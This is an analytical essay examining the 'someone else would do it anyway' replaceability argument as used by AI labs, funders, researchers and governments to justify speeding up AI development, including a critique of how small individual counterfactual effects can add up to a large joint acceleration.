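# "Someone Else Would Do It Anyway": How the Argument Adds Up Across AI Developers

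## The argument and the objection to it

The replaceability argument is that an act matters little if someone else would have done it anyway. It is a familiar excuse for doubtful work, and some people who build artificial intelligence despite fearing its effects now rely on it. One objection is that many of them can rely on it at once. If every lab, funder and researcher who wants AI to develop more slowly goes ahead because the others will anyway, AI develops quickly, and they have all contributed to an outcome none of them wanted.

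### One job offer

Take an engineer with an offer from a frontier lab, a developer whose models are among the most capable in existence. The job is to make the next model more capable. The engineer believes that such models may soon be able to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody yet knows how to make them safe. But plenty of other people applied, and the lab will not leave the desk empty. So the engineer reasons:

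1. If I take the job, my work will help to bring dangerous AI nearer.
2. If I turn it down, someone else will do the same work, about as well and about as soon.
3. So dangerous AI will arrive at about the same time whichever I choose.
4. The harm that counts against an act is the difference the act makes, compared with what would have happened without it.
5. So the harm of bringing dangerous AI nearer counts for little against my taking the job.

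Steps 1 and 2 are predictions. Step 4 is a moral claim, and without it nothing follows about what the engineer should do.

People inside the labs face this choice. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public appeal to other lab researchers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon asked whether researchers should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

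The difference in step 4 is the act's counterfactual effect. This is the difference between what happens if one agent (a person, company or funder) acts and what would have happened if that agent alone had not. A group's joint effect is the difference between what happens if the whole group acts and what would have happened if none of its members had.

The harm is acceleration, which means AI reaching a given level of capability sooner than it otherwise would. People who fear it think that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and that preventing one will take research and rules that do not exist yet. The sooner the systems arrive, the less time there is for that work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers, calls this argument "very powerful" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

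Someone who thinks faster AI is good doesn't need the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. There are serious arguments for that view. If research slows while the supply of computing power keeps growing, later progress may come in a rush, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. If advanced AI arrives earlier, there might also be fewer developers in the field at the critical moment. One of the eleven unnamed experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* weighed considerations like these against the loss of time for safety work and thought the two sides were comparably strong. The engineer in the example has considered all this and still thinks acceleration is bad.

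### Three things people mean by it

Step 2 has variants, and they need different evidence.

The plainest version of the argument is "my refusal changes nothing". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI systems, gave it when he left Google in 2023, calling it "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). Taken literally, "changes nothing" is false if the work would have come even slightly later or been slightly worse without Hinton, though perhaps the difference would be too small to matter.

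Others say "my work brings the result forward only slightly". This version requires only that one person's contribution be tiny beside everyone else's, not that someone else would take their place. One expert in the survey estimated the contribution from attendance at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 6,000 authors attended in 2021, so one more person is an increase of 1/6,000. This version still implies some harm, so it needs a benefit to set against it. The expert suggested the good that a safety-minded person could do after learning the field and gaining influence in it. Another of the eleven experts disagreed about the size of the contribution, arguing that AI is a small field with its talent concentrated at the top, and that the best researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. If that is right, 1/6,000 is far too low an estimate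 for the people frontier labs most want to hire.

Another version of the argument, "better me than someone less careful", makes refusal the harmful choice. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so their company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. That is one former employee's impression after four months at the company, but it points to a weakness in the argument. The argument depends on a low opinion of one's competitors, and people in a race are poorly placed to judge their rivals.

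Joe Carlsmith makes a more guarded version of the argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He left the philanthropic funder in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He felt worse about an AI landscape without Anthropic than one with it, though he was less sure than he would like that the company does more good than harm. He considered his own job separately, and thought that working at a harmful company could still be right if the particular work was good. The company and the employee therefore have separate counterfactual effects, and a favourable estimate of one does not settle the other.

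It is easy to switch between these claims, but they are less compatible than they seem. If it makes no difference who does the work, it cannot matter that the person doing it is careful. An engineer who wants to make both claims has to say that refusing would not change when dangerous AI arrives but would make the work less safe. That may be true of some jobs. It is harder to believe when the whole purpose of the job is to make models more capable, and the lab chose this engineer because the other candidates seemed less good at it.

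### Where the idea came from

The argument came to AI from career advice, where it was at first mostly a warning against taking too much credit. In the 80,000 Hours version, a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held the post and done many of the same operations, so the choice probably saved fewer than 100 lives. Jeff Kaufman's *Replaceability* (2012) works through a similar case with figures. If an unusually good surgeon saves 4,400 lives over a career and the replacement would have saved 4,000, the counterfactual effect of the surgeon's career choice is 400 lives saved. If the surgeon is worse than the replacement and saves only 3,600, the effect is 400 lives lost.

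Surgeons also show how much counterfactual and joint effects can differ. If every surgeon had an equally good substitute waiting, each surgeon's counterfactual effect would be zero, but the joint effect of all the surgeons and their substitutes would still be every life that surgery saves.

In 2012 Sebastian Farquhar applied the same reasoning to harmful jobs in 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*. His example was investment banking, which he assumed for the sake of argument does harm. He argued that someone would fill the post anyway, and that an ethically minded banker who gave away half of a large salary would probably behave better than whoever would otherwise have the job, and would certainly donate more. He added that taking the job would still do some harm, so nobody should take such a job unless they would put it to good use.

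MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gave the idea its academic form. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill's next example was an engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company and plans to donate much of the salary. Since another engineer would otherwise take the job and emit just as much carbon dioxide, the donor's taking it leaves nobody worse off and some people better off. MacAskill's historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately managed them less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

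Schindler is an awkward model for an engineer at a frontier lab. He was admirable partly because he did the harmful work badly, and nobody who defends taking a capabilities job proposes to do that. A case MacAskill took from the philosopher Bernard Williams fits better. George, who opposes chemical weapons, is told that a keener person will take a job at a weapons factory if he declines it. Williams thought George's convictions still gave him a strong reason to decline. MacAskill granted this, but replied that many people choosing a career have no such convictions against the industry, or hold them by mistake. But an engineer who fears what the lab is building does have such convictions.

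Critics disputed the prediction in step 2. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn pointed out that some firms have no fixed number of posts and hire every good enough candidate they can find, so a person who joins displaces nobody and the firm is smaller without them. Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, replied in the comments that the organisation had only ever claimed that a worker's true effect is less than it appears. Todd wrote that in an ordinary job market, one more willing worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. By that estimate, the replacement rate, which is the share of the work that others make up when someone withdraws, is between 20% and 80%, well short of 100%.

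In 2015 Todd went further and publicly qualified 80,000 Hours' earlier position. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, he stood by the basic point but conceded that the organisation had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view", in which a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He apologised for this and for being slow to correct it. The first misuse the post lists is "ignoring direct harm", or taking a harmful job on the ground that someone else would have done the harm anyway. The argument shows only that the true effect is smaller than the visible one, not how much smaller. If it is half as large, then "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

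Todd gave several reasons why the size of the reduction is hard to know. The employer may not find anyone else at that salary, the person who got the offer is probably better than the runner-up, and the rejected runner-up does something else that has its own effects. Five years later, in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), he guessed that the best candidate for a job might well have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability would at worst halve the best candidate's effect. He was talking about organisations that do good, but the same arithmetic applies to those that do harm.

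The 2015 post also objected to step 4. On most moral theories that do not judge acts purely by their consequences, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway.

When 80,000 Hours discussed frontier labs directly, it applied both objections. A job offer is some evidence that the engineer would do the work better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so an extra engineer probably adds to the work done. Someone who believes the work is harmful also has a common-sense moral reason not to do it, even if someone else will.

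### The aggregation critique

Suppose, though, that the engineer has the numbers right, and that refusing really would change next to nothing. The aggregation critique is for this case. Farquhar had already described the problem in a sequel, 80,000 Hours' *Collective Action*. A group of altruistic graduates all think an industry harmful. Each expects to add only a little harm by joining it, and to do much more good with the salary. So they all join, and each of them thinks it would have been better if none had. Applied to AI, the critique runs:

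1. Many labs, funders and researchers would each prefer AI to advance more slowly.
2. Each may be right that its own restraint, with everyone else carrying on, would change little.
3. If each therefore treats acceleration as no reason to hold back, they all go ahead.
4. The joint effect of their all going ahead may be a large acceleration, which every one of them thinks harmful.
5. So the counterfactual effect of a single act cannot be the whole measure of the harm that counts against it.

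The critique targets the moral premise, step 4 of the engineer's reasoning. It relies on the prediction in step 2, so it gives the engineer no reason to think that the estimate was too low. Kuhn's point about hiring would give the engineer such a reason, if it holds for the lab in question. A person can accept either objection without the other. The critique also differs from the hitman case because it depends on many people being involved, while the hitman case would count against a lone wrongdoer with a single substitute.

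A defender will dispute the step from 4 to 5. Nobody chooses for the whole group, and it is not obvious why an engineer should be responsible for a joint effect that one refusal would barely change.

Farquhar's own answer was instead that the graduates do not all decide at the same time. Each can see how many have already joined. As the industry fills with generous and careful people, each new one is less of an improvement on whoever would otherwise have taken the job, until joining is no longer worthwhile. An organisation such as 80,000 Hours could help by tracking how many have joined.

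This reply is fair for "better me than someone less careful", because as a lab employs more careful people, the next applicant is more likely to be careful too, and the case for taking the job yourself gets weaker. The other two versions become more convincing as more people act on them. When more people are willing to do the work, it is more likely to be true that one refusal changes nothing, and as the field grows, any one person's share of it shrinks. The reasoning itself therefore gives the next engineer no reason to stop.

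How much this matters depends on who is making the argument. The expert who divided by 6,000 was thinking of individuals, and added that the calculation "doesn't apply to big actors, like significant labs or funders".

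## Labs, funders and researchers who have relied on the argument

Labs and funders have still used the argument, and OpenAI began with it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which could attract many of the top fifty or so people and arrange for the technology to belong to the world. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it.

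Altman's argument was a version of "better me than someone less careful", with Google as the less careful developer. He assumed that AI would arrive eventually and concluded that someone other than Google should get there first. A lab that starts behind Google can only do that by moving faster than Google. Even if nobody could have stopped AI, people could still change when it arrived, and Altman's plan was likely to make it arrive sooner.

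### From OpenAI to Mechanize

Musk answered that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware. He himself feared that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, the lab Google had bought in 2014, "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) By November the plan was for a nonprofit with Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board. In an email that OpenAI has published, Altman said the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. As he described it, the rule didn't cover building such technology. OpenAI announced its founding that December.

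In 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. The company says it works at the frontier partly because much safety research needs the most capable models, which only frontier labs have. Its other reason is the replaceability argument. Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others who care less.

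*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a change in Anthropic's view of how close to the frontier a careful developer needs to be. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before writing the letter. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time it came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones.

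In a footnote to his post on joining Anthropic, Carlsmith notes some evidence that early investors believed the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, which would conflict with what it does now. He also thinks it made sacrifices in the past to hold back. He would count a broken promise against the company, but he distinguishes that from being sincerely reluctant to push the frontier and later doing so.

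The argument may explain some of the drift. If the danger is that a careless developer will lead, a careful developer doesn't remove that danger by staying slightly behind. So whenever a rival speeds up, the reasoning that justified being near the frontier also justifies moving up to it.

Musk came to see OpenAI much as he and Altman had once seen Google. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. That July he launched his own lab, xAI. He said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. In a 2024 blog post that Fortune (2024) quotes, OpenAI's founders complained that Musk had told them they would fail, "started a competitor", and then sued them once they made progress without him.

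Musk helped fund OpenAI as an answer to Google, then founded xAI as an answer to OpenAI. In 2015 Altman had a single rival in mind. By 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all building frontier models, and the last three had each been founded on the belief that someone worse would otherwise lead. The founders may all have been right about the rivals they worried about, but each lab founded on this reasoning gave the next founder another competitor to distrust.

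Mechanize's founders welcome what the others fear. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI, and aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation "ourselves, or to wait for others".

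Much of their evidence is about simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, with no contact for over 10,000 years, had both arrived at irrigation, money, street grids and the number zero. The authors then discuss technologies that people seem to have refused. They argue that countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but that nothing substitutes for nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop their spread. They accept human cloning as a real exception, but say it would take decades to give anybody an advantage.

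All this bears on whether a technology arrives and in what order, whereas acceleration is about when it arrives. On timing, Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology. They estimate that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Although that is short compared with the history of the telephone, two years is a long time for someone who hopes to finish safety research first.

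The Cosmos Institute replied that belief in inevitability is "more akin to faith than law", and that the essay uses it to excuse people who accelerate harmful technologies. The founders don't need that excuse, because they think full automation will bring cures and longer lives, and say that hastening it is desirable. *You Better Mechanize*, a critical review of the company, similarly argues that the founders already had more than enough reason to start it, given their beliefs that AGI was fairly far off and its problems fairly easy. But readers may not share the founders' optimism, and the essay closes with the recruitment notice "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" An engineer who dreaded full automation and took the job anyway would be relying on the claim that it is inevitable.

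### Funders

An investor can make the same argument about money. If a funding round will fill anyway, a careful investor who joins it gives the lab no extra money and displaces someone who cares less about safety. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and became one of the main donors to work on AI risk, has explained his investments this way. He invested early in DeepMind, partly to stay close to its founders and talk to them about safety, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large round, of $124 million. By 2023 he doubted that the strategy had worked.

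The reasoning is most plausible for a popular company that turns investors away. It is less plausible for a new lab's first funding round, because a lead investor helps set the terms and gives others the confidence to follow.

Open Philanthropy (2017) had another reason for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what the money paid for. It thought that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably be among the most important organisations, and that a close relationship with OpenAI was very valuable.

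Open Philanthropy seems to have taken OpenAI's progress as given. Its published reasoning does not list acceleration among the downsides, and it mentions OpenAI's other sources of money only to explain why Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share it would be providing. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years later both Amodeis were among Anthropic's founders. None of this makes the judgement wrong, but the argument depends on knowing who the careful people are, and Karnofsky had close personal ties to some of the people being judged.

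*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post from that spring, suggested that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement. By the post's count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, has since denied that the money sped AI up. He put the chance that OpenAI needed it to start at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more. He also hoped that taking part had slowed AI down.

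One critic replied that more money lets a lab run more experiments. In the critic's example, each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract the next big investor. A lab with only a $30 million grant has a 26% chance of at least one success. If the lab can already pay for 100 experiments, its chance is 63%, and the grant's 30 extra experiments raise it to 73%. On this model, the grant matters less the more money a lab has from elsewhere, but it always matters somewhat. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of another AI lab, and in his experience the next round came from an investor who liked the story, though smaller milestones along the way helped.

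Fortune reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Musk gave it under $45 million during its years as a nonprofit, while other donors gave over $90 million. If the second figure includes the grant, Open Philanthropy gave roughly a fifth of the total. Other donors might have replaced that money, but it was not a trivial amount.

When an interviewer later asked about the grant, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad. He defended the grant by saying that OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than the company he guessed would have existed in its place. His claim was about what would have replaced OpenAI, while Moskovitz's was about what would have replaced the grant, and either could be true without the other. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky, as a board member, had pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that influence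 on a board is hard to prove. The grant's benefit is therefore about as uncertain as its harm.

### Researchers

Paul Christiano has put figures on his own contribution, which few others who use the argument have tried to do. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Christiano saw RLHF as a basic step needed before harder work on making AI do what people want. It also makes a model a better product, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT.

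In 2023 he defended the work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He thought that RLHF had so far mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that the more valuable RLHF became, the more "overdetermined" it was that somebody would do it, meaning that more people were ready to do it than were needed. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. That might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. These guesses are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

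A critic answered that RLHF was almost the only big difference between ChatGPT and the model before it. The critic said ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation, and thought these effects were worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic also disputed that others had been about to do the same. Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab that had built its own RLHF system by then, and the critic argued that it shouldn't count because so many of its people had come from OpenAI. This last point is a good one and applies well beyond RLHF, because work that a lab's former staff repeat elsewhere is weak evidence that people with no connection to the lab would have done it.

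Christiano credited much of ChatGPT's success to its free, simple chat window. He argued that the public had not noticed how good the models had become and would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected to how the critic assigned credit, saying that if every release, discovery and executive decision got this much, the causes would together explain 100,000% of the variation in AI investment instead of 100%.

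The two disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic was comparing the $10 billion with a guess of $200–500 billion for all AI investment in 2023, which made it an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and thought the increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The critic still wanted to multiply the effect of the money by three to five, because it would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which outsiders believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF, as a sign that the substitutes were poor.

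Another reader said that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway, and the work was neutral at best. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect most science has. He was claiming that his work changed the date of RLHF only slightly, and that the gain to safety research outweighed this. The critic remembered people defending RLHF research on the grounds that it might not happen without them. The argument most easily goes wrong when people use a high replacement rate to discount the harm but not the benefit, without giving a reason why the two differ.

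Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic show how much the argument is sometimes used to justify. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks that no developer has an adequate plan, and that the medical and economic benefits do not justify the danger. He writes that the only viable justifications left for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He adds that there are bad versions of this too, such as wanting to be part of the action.

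He works on Claude's character, so he is not defending an offer like the engineer's, but his case for the company still rests on what it adds. He lists things a frontier lab is well placed to do, including research on its own models, publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic cripples its business to do these things. He also sees a weakness in his test of picturing the field without Anthropic, because one has to ask what all its staff would be doing instead.

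In a footnote, Carlsmith considers something close to the aggregation critique. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does but both would prefer that neither raced, then Anthropic might do best to follow the policy it wants every lab to follow. Carlsmith answers that some developers seem set to race ahead whatever anyone else does, and would not match Anthropic's restraint. He may be right, but his answer depends on judging rivals' intentions, and he doesn't name the rivals he means. He does think it possible that Anthropic should one day drop out of the race on its own.

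One reader called the post a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and suggested that Carlsmith would do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Another thought he had merely weighed the objections and replies differently. Someone also ran the post through an automated reviewer, and the resulting review included the criticism that he had not explored how safety-minded researchers might each use similar justifications to rationalise joining labs they considered dangerous.

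### Washington's version

Governments can make the argument about one another. In May 2025, an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government might have to pause AI development. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Although he posed this as a question, the Trump administration has been keen to win the race with China, as Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to outpace Chinese companies.

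Unlike an engineer or a lab, a government can stop every lab on its territory at once, so when it says that someone else would do the work, it can only mean developers in other countries. American labs that justify their pace by pointing to each other would lose that justification if the US government stopped them all.

### New effort or moved effort

Whether the new labs brought AI nearer depends on how much of the money and work was new. The people mostly came from other labs. Altman planned to recruit from a known group of about fifty, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that several important employees of Thinking Machines, Murati's lab, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Moves between labs don't enlarge the field by themselves, but a lab that loses a researcher will usually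 hire another, and some of those hires come from outside AI.

Some of the effort at OpenAI also came from people who had gone there out of concern for safety. In a conversation with colleagues, Dario Amodei agreed that the early work on scaling up language models at OpenAI was done within the safety team he started. Its members wanted to forecast where AI was going, partly so that others would take them and their concerns seriously. Scaling turned out to be the main route to more capable models. One defender of the Open Philanthropy grant guessed that safety-motivated people working at OpenAI had brought AGI six months to three years closer. The commenter showed no working and admitted that other people's figures were usually lower. The guess is far higher than Christiano's few days, but his estimate was for one person rather than a whole group.

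It is harder to tell where the money would otherwise have gone. The investors who valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion might have put their money into OpenAI, or into something unrelated to AI. Moskovitz's view of the 2017 grant was that a promising lab will find money somewhere. If so, a particular donor adds little, but the lab still adds something because it attracts the money.

The best evidence that a new developer adds to the total effort is how its rivals responded, since a response to a new competitor is more than the same work moved to a different company. Christiano and his critic disagreed about how large the reaction to ChatGPT was and how soon something else would have provoked it, but neither put the effect at zero. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier itself, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive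 self-improvement, and helping China through distillation (training a model on the output of a better one).

Some of these might have happened without Anthropic. Chinese developers who could not distil Claude could have distilled a model from OpenAI, and the people who pushed the frontier at Anthropic might have pushed it elsewhere. The pressure on rivals is less likely to have arisen anyway, because a lab with one strong competitor can wait longer than a lab with two, even if the total pool of researchers is the same. This is an inference about how companies behave, though, and Zarkesh does not measure it.

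### Two resignations

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduces the thread in which Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but kept racing because they distrusted every rival.

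Coxon rejected the idea that the race had to be taken as given. He wrote that trying to solve safety at speed would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better path. He also thought recent incidents had made agreements between American labs more achievable. If he is right, "it's happening anyway" is partly a prediction about what the labs themselves will decide.

Huamani reports that the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with it. Neither company immediately answered her request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and within days its chief executive urged AI companies to slow down, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

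Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about the industry, thinks Coxon is sincere but doubts Coxon's account of the danger. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that many people at the frontier labs, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how the technology looks to outsiders. He sees no proof that recursive self-improvement leads where they expect, and thinks they underrate the human bottlenecks in building models. If he is right, the labs have done less harm by speeding up than Coxon fears. Anthropic's own justification would also be weaker, because the less dangerous the technology is, the less it matters that careful people build it first.

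Zarkesh's letter, from late November 2026, is gentler and in some ways more damaging. Zarkesh still believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, and credits the company with publishing valuable safety research, letting outside evaluators work within the company, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Even so, Zarkesh finds the company's net effect hard to justify. Besides criticizing the acceleration, Zarkesh blames Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and of China for holding back cooperation.

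Zarkesh thinks the two are connected. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead, so thinking better of OpenAI would weaken its case for speed. This gives it a reason to stay distrustful. Employees who want to feel that their work is doing good have the same reason. Zarkesh reports seeing the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving, and a few months of conversations with people at other labs did much to change Zarkesh's view.

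The people in those conversations had their own employers to defend, so they may have been biased too. But Zarkesh's point holds whether or not OpenAI is trustworthy, as long as Anthropic's staff would have something to lose by discovering that it was.

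## Why small individual effects can hide a large joint one

Suppose the staff of every lab judged their rivals fairly and worked out correctly what their own restraint would achieve. Added together, those estimates could still fall far short of what the labs do as a group. Let D be the number of months until AI reaches some dangerous level of capability, given which labs are at work. Then:

- counterfactual effect of one lab = D(every lab but that one) − D(every lab)
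- joint effect of a group = D(every lab outside the group) − D(every lab)

Adding up the counterfactual effects of a group's members need not give the group's joint effect.

### Ten labs

Suppose a field has k equally productive labs, and the capability arrives after 24 + 96/k months. The 24 months cover steps that adding labs cannot speed up, such as building power stations. The remaining work can be divided among the labs and would take one lab 96 months. Ten labs would finish it in 9.6 months, so the capability would arrive after 33.6 months.

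If one lab leaves, the other nine take 24 + 96/9 months, or about 34.7, which delays the capability by about 1.1 months. Each of the ten labs gets the same answer when it considers leaving on its own, and each is right. But if nine leave, the remaining lab needs 120 months. That is a delay of 86.4 months, or more than seven years, while nine times the delay from one lab leaving is only 9.6 months.

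| Labs that leave | Months until the capability arrives | Delay in months | One lab's delay times the number leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 43.2 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 56.0 | 22.4 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 120.0 | 86.4 | 9.6 |

The missing months show up when the labs leave one at a time. The first departure adds 1.1 months, the second 1.3 and the third 1.7. The seventh adds 8, the eighth 16 and the ninth 48, and all nine together add 86.4 months. But each lab calculates its own counterfactual effect as if it were the first to leave, so it counts only 1.1 months.

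The 24 and the 96 are arbitrary. Whatever their values, the joint effect of nine labs leaving is nine times the sum of their counterfactual effects. But the ratio depends heavily on how many labs leave. For three labs, the sum is 3.2 months, fairly close to the true joint effect of 4.1, and more than half of the 86.4 months comes from the last departure alone. The example therefore offers little to someone who hopes that two or three careful labs could give the world several more years by stopping, because it describes a field in which nearly everybody would rather go slower.

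Each of the ten labs also does a tenth of the shared work. These shares add up to the whole, but the months by which each lab brings the date forward don't add up to the labs' joint effect. A lab could accurately say either "we do a tenth of the work" or "we bring the date forward by a month", but the second sounds much more innocent.

### When separate effects add up

Overdetermination, where more agents act than the outcome requires, is the extreme case. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld, and release it publicly. One release is enough to cause the full damage, which Sempere sets at 10 million units, so all ten people would have to refrain to prevent it. Each person's counterfactual effect is zero because the other nine would have gone ahead anyway, and adding up these individual effects therefore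 misses all of the harm.

When the outcome is a date, individual effects of exactly zero are less common, but the individual effects can still add up to much less than the joint one. Suppose ten labs work separately on the same result and would reach it in months 30, 32, 34 and so on up to 48, and the first to finish publishes it. If only the leader gives up, the result arrives two months later. If only one of the other labs gives up, the date doesn't change. The ten counterfactual effects therefore add up to two months, yet if the nine fastest labs all gave up, the result would arrive 18 months later.

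The double inventions that Mechanize's founders collected fit this pattern. Héroult's discovery shows that the world could have had cheap aluminium without Hall, but not that it would have come just as soon if neither man had made the discovery.

Diminishing returns are the milder case. In the ten-lab example, each additional lab brings the date forward by less than the one before, so the sum of the counterfactual effects is again too low. There are reasons to expect this in AI. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that conventional models of research allow for a doubling of researchers that does not double the rate of progress. It adds that some things can't be hurried at all. For example, no number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's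 *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on faster progress. If one of ten teams queuing for the same chips leaves, the other nine use its turn, but if nine leave, most of the chips stand idle.

By contrast, when each researcher brings powerful AI a few days closer whatever the others do, their effects add. The mistake here is to count only one researcher's effect. Paul Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI about four days closer, and he thought he was among the 100 people who had sped AI up most. If each of the 100 had matched him, and their effects added, they would have brought it about 400 days closer.

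In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of online comments, Coelho asked how many of the best researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI over the next year, if the labs could hire replacements at once. One rough answer was about 100. That is roughly consistent with Christiano's few tenths of a percent per person, since a hundred people at 0.3% to 0.5% each add up to 30% to 50%. Both figures are guesses, and the two people who made them may have had different groups in mind, but one researcher quitting could make little difference even if a hundred quitting would halve the pace.

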